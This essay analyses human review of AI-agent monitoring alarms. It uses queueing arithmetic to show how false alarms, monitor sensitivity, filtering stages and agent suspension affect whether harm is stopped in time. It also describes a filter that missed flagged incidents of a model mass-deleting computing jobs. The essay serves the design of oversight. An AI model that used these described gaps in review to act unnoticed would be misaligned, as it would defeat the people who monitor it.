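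With five alarms an hour, the reviewer is free for an average of ten minutes in every hour, yet an alarm that takes ten minutes to review takes an hour to resolve. It spends the other 50 minutes waiting, entirely because arrivals and review times are irregular. If an alarm arrived exactly every 12 minutes and each review took exactly ten, none would wait. Real alarms probably bunch together more than random ones do, because one incident can set off many, so real waits may be longer.

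Raising the alarm and stopping the agent also take time. If an action becomes irreversible after an hour, the alarm takes 20 minutes to appear and stopping the agent takes 10, that leaves 30 minutes for waiting and review. At five alarms an hour, the reviewer would finish in time for only 39% of alarms.

Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags. If staff could review 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks. This is probably too pessimistic, because 50 is the number of transcripts Anthropic's staff review in a normal week, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could speed up in an emergency. Many of the flags might also come from the same few runs, so one decision would settle hundreds of them.

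But a team with little spare capacity recovers slowly even if it reviews alarms much faster. The reviewer in the example, working around the clock, can handle 1,008 alarms a week, or six an hour. If 5,000 extra alarms arrived while the usual five an hour continued, the backlog would shrink by only one alarm an hour and take about seven months to clear.

### How false alarms use up the window

Suppose that one alarm in 50 is real, so 4.9 of the five alarms an hour are false. If only the real alarms arrived, each would take about 10 minutes to resolve on average. With the false ones also in the queue, each real alarm takes an hour on average, so false alarms take up about 50 minutes of the time available to stop each real problem. Halving the number of false alarms would cut the average to 17 minutes and raise the share of alarms resolved within 30 minutes from 39% to 82%.

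For the same reason, making a monitor more sensitive can reduce the harm it stops. Suppose one setting flags 80% of harmful actions and raises 4 alarms an hour in total, while a more sensitive setting flags 95% and raises 5.5.

| Time left after the alarm | 80% flagged, 4 alarms an hour | 95% flagged, 5.5 alarms an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 51% caught in time | 21% caught in time |
| 24 hours | 80% | 95% |

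The sensitive setting is better when reviewers have a day to respond and much worse when they have half an hour. The right setting depends on the time available and the number of reviewers, as well as the monitor's accuracy.

Companies deal with the volume of alarms by adding a filter between the monitor and the reviewers. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a second automatic stage that removes 95% of the alarms from one of its monitors. A summarising tool then selects around 30 cases a week from that monitor for a researcher. A filter that removes 95% of alarms would reduce 100 an hour to the five in the example. Without it, the company in that example would need at least 17 reviewers on duty.

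But a filter also removes some real alarms, and people never review those. Anthropic tested this filter by adding five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers. In actual use, the monitor flagged two incidents in which the model had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the later stages didn't pass either one on to the researchers. Anthropic thinks the filter missed them because it focuses on more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

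When a case gets through, staff report it on the company's internal Slack and decide how much effort to put into investigating it. This can add further delay. The delay may be acceptable because Anthropic describes its monitoring as a defence against "the threats that we can recover from", and delayed review protects only against harm that can still be undone when the review ends.

### What it costs to shorten the wait

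The table shows what several changes would do to the queue of five alarms an hour.

| Arrangement | Average time to a verdict | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60 minutes | |
| Two reviewers | 12 minutes | Each is busy only 42% of the time |
| One reviewer, severe alarms first | 19 minutes if severe, 65 if not | A wrongly rated alarm waits longer |
| One reviewer, agents suspended | 60 minutes, but the agent waits | Five agents idle on average |

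Adding a second reviewer cuts the average delay by four-fifths, because both are rarely busy at once. With two reviewers, 92% of alarms get a verdict within 30 minutes. But keeping one more person on duty at all hours takes at least four extra full-time staff, since a week has 168 hours. A manager who sees reviewers idle for more than half their shift will be tempted to remove one, which would bring back the one-hour delay. Long stretches without alarms may also make reviewers less attentive.

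Reviewing severe alarms first cuts the time they take from 60 minutes to 19 and adds only about five minutes to the others. These figures in the table assume that one alarm in ten is severe and that the reviewer finishes the current case before starting a severe one. The method depends on accurate severity ratings, and at Hugging Face the rating was too low. When a queue is very busy, reviewers may never look at an alarm with a low rating.

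### Suspending the agent until a person answers

Under suspension by default, an alarm pauses the agent until a person lets it continue. As with approval before action, people can still stop the action during the review, so a slow review delays the agent's work instead of causing harm. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is a delayed version of this policy.

The average number of suspended agents is the rate at which alarms arrive multiplied by the average time to a verdict, assuming each alarm concerns a different agent. At five alarms an hour and an average of one hour each, five agents are suspended. At 5.8 alarms an hour, the average time rises to five hours and 29 agents are suspended. If one alarm in 50 is real, the company loses 50 hours of agents' time for each real problem it holds back, at an average of one hour per alarm. That loss is small if the alarms protect a live database,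 but large if they only catch untidy code. At five alarms an hour, a second reviewer would reduce the average number of suspended agents from five to one, so suspending agents and adding a reviewer work well together.

Suspending an agent can also cause damage. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable, so the software needs a safe place to pause. Colleagues waiting for suspended agents will press the reviewer to hurry, and hurried reviewers approve by habit. Pistillo and colleagues warn that long review times may lead companies to let AI agents handle the flags instead. This pressure already exists, and they cite Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

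Suspending an action helps only if the alarm arrives before the action becomes irreversible, so the monitor has to work while the agent is running. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitoring that either halts the agent or passes the decision to a person. How strict the monitoring should be depends on the stakes, whether the action is reversible, and what the agent can do. By these criteria, payments, deletions and outgoing messages are the strongest candidates for suspension. The report cautions that such monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the people who receive its alarms.

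According to Pistillo and colleagues, many blocking monitors stop only a single action, after which the agent carries on and may try something else. Pausing the agent until a person answers would prevent that but would mean more waiting.

### Working while a question waits

An agent can sometimes keep working while it waits for a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time. Each agent is missing a piece of information. In each period it can search existing records, do work that doesn't depend on the answer, or wait, and it can also send the person a question. If it finds the answer before the person replies, it withdraws the question. The model assigns a penalty to every period a task is unfinished, every search, every interruption and every answer.

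Their method for coordinating the agents estimates how much two tasks would delay each other if they shared the person. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, which included always asking the person and searching once before asking. Always asking did worst when the person was rarely available, and searching once before asking did worst when the person was always available. In trials where language models did the work, agents that always asked did as well as those using the method when the person was always available and searching had a high cost.

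The drawback is that agents with other work to do may ask more often. An agent with nothing else to do may search first because it loses time while it waits, but one with useful work left loses less time and asks immediately. In one of the paper's examples, adding a single unit of such work raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%. If alarms rose by the same proportion, the reviewer in the earlier example would receive six an hour instead of four, and the queue would keep growing.

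Wang and colleagues also prove that no ranking based on each task alone is always best. In their example, task A is urgent but its agent will probably find the answer itself, while task B is less urgent and its agent probably won't. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, B should go first, because A's agent may find its answer in the meantime and leave the person free for the third task. However, the wrong order raises the total cost by less than 1% in the first case and about 4% in the second, so ranking alarms by severity may be good enough for a short queue.

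These results only partly apply to alarms. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the person handles one question at a time, but reviewers make mistakes and people often answer several questions in one sitting. More importantly, an agent that asks which time zone to use can be trusted to decide which of its work depends on the answer, and to withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. When the alarm is about the agent's own conduct, the agent should not make either decision. A person or separate software would have to choose what work the agent may continue, such as reading files or editing a copy that staff can discard, and only the reviewer should be able to close the alarm.
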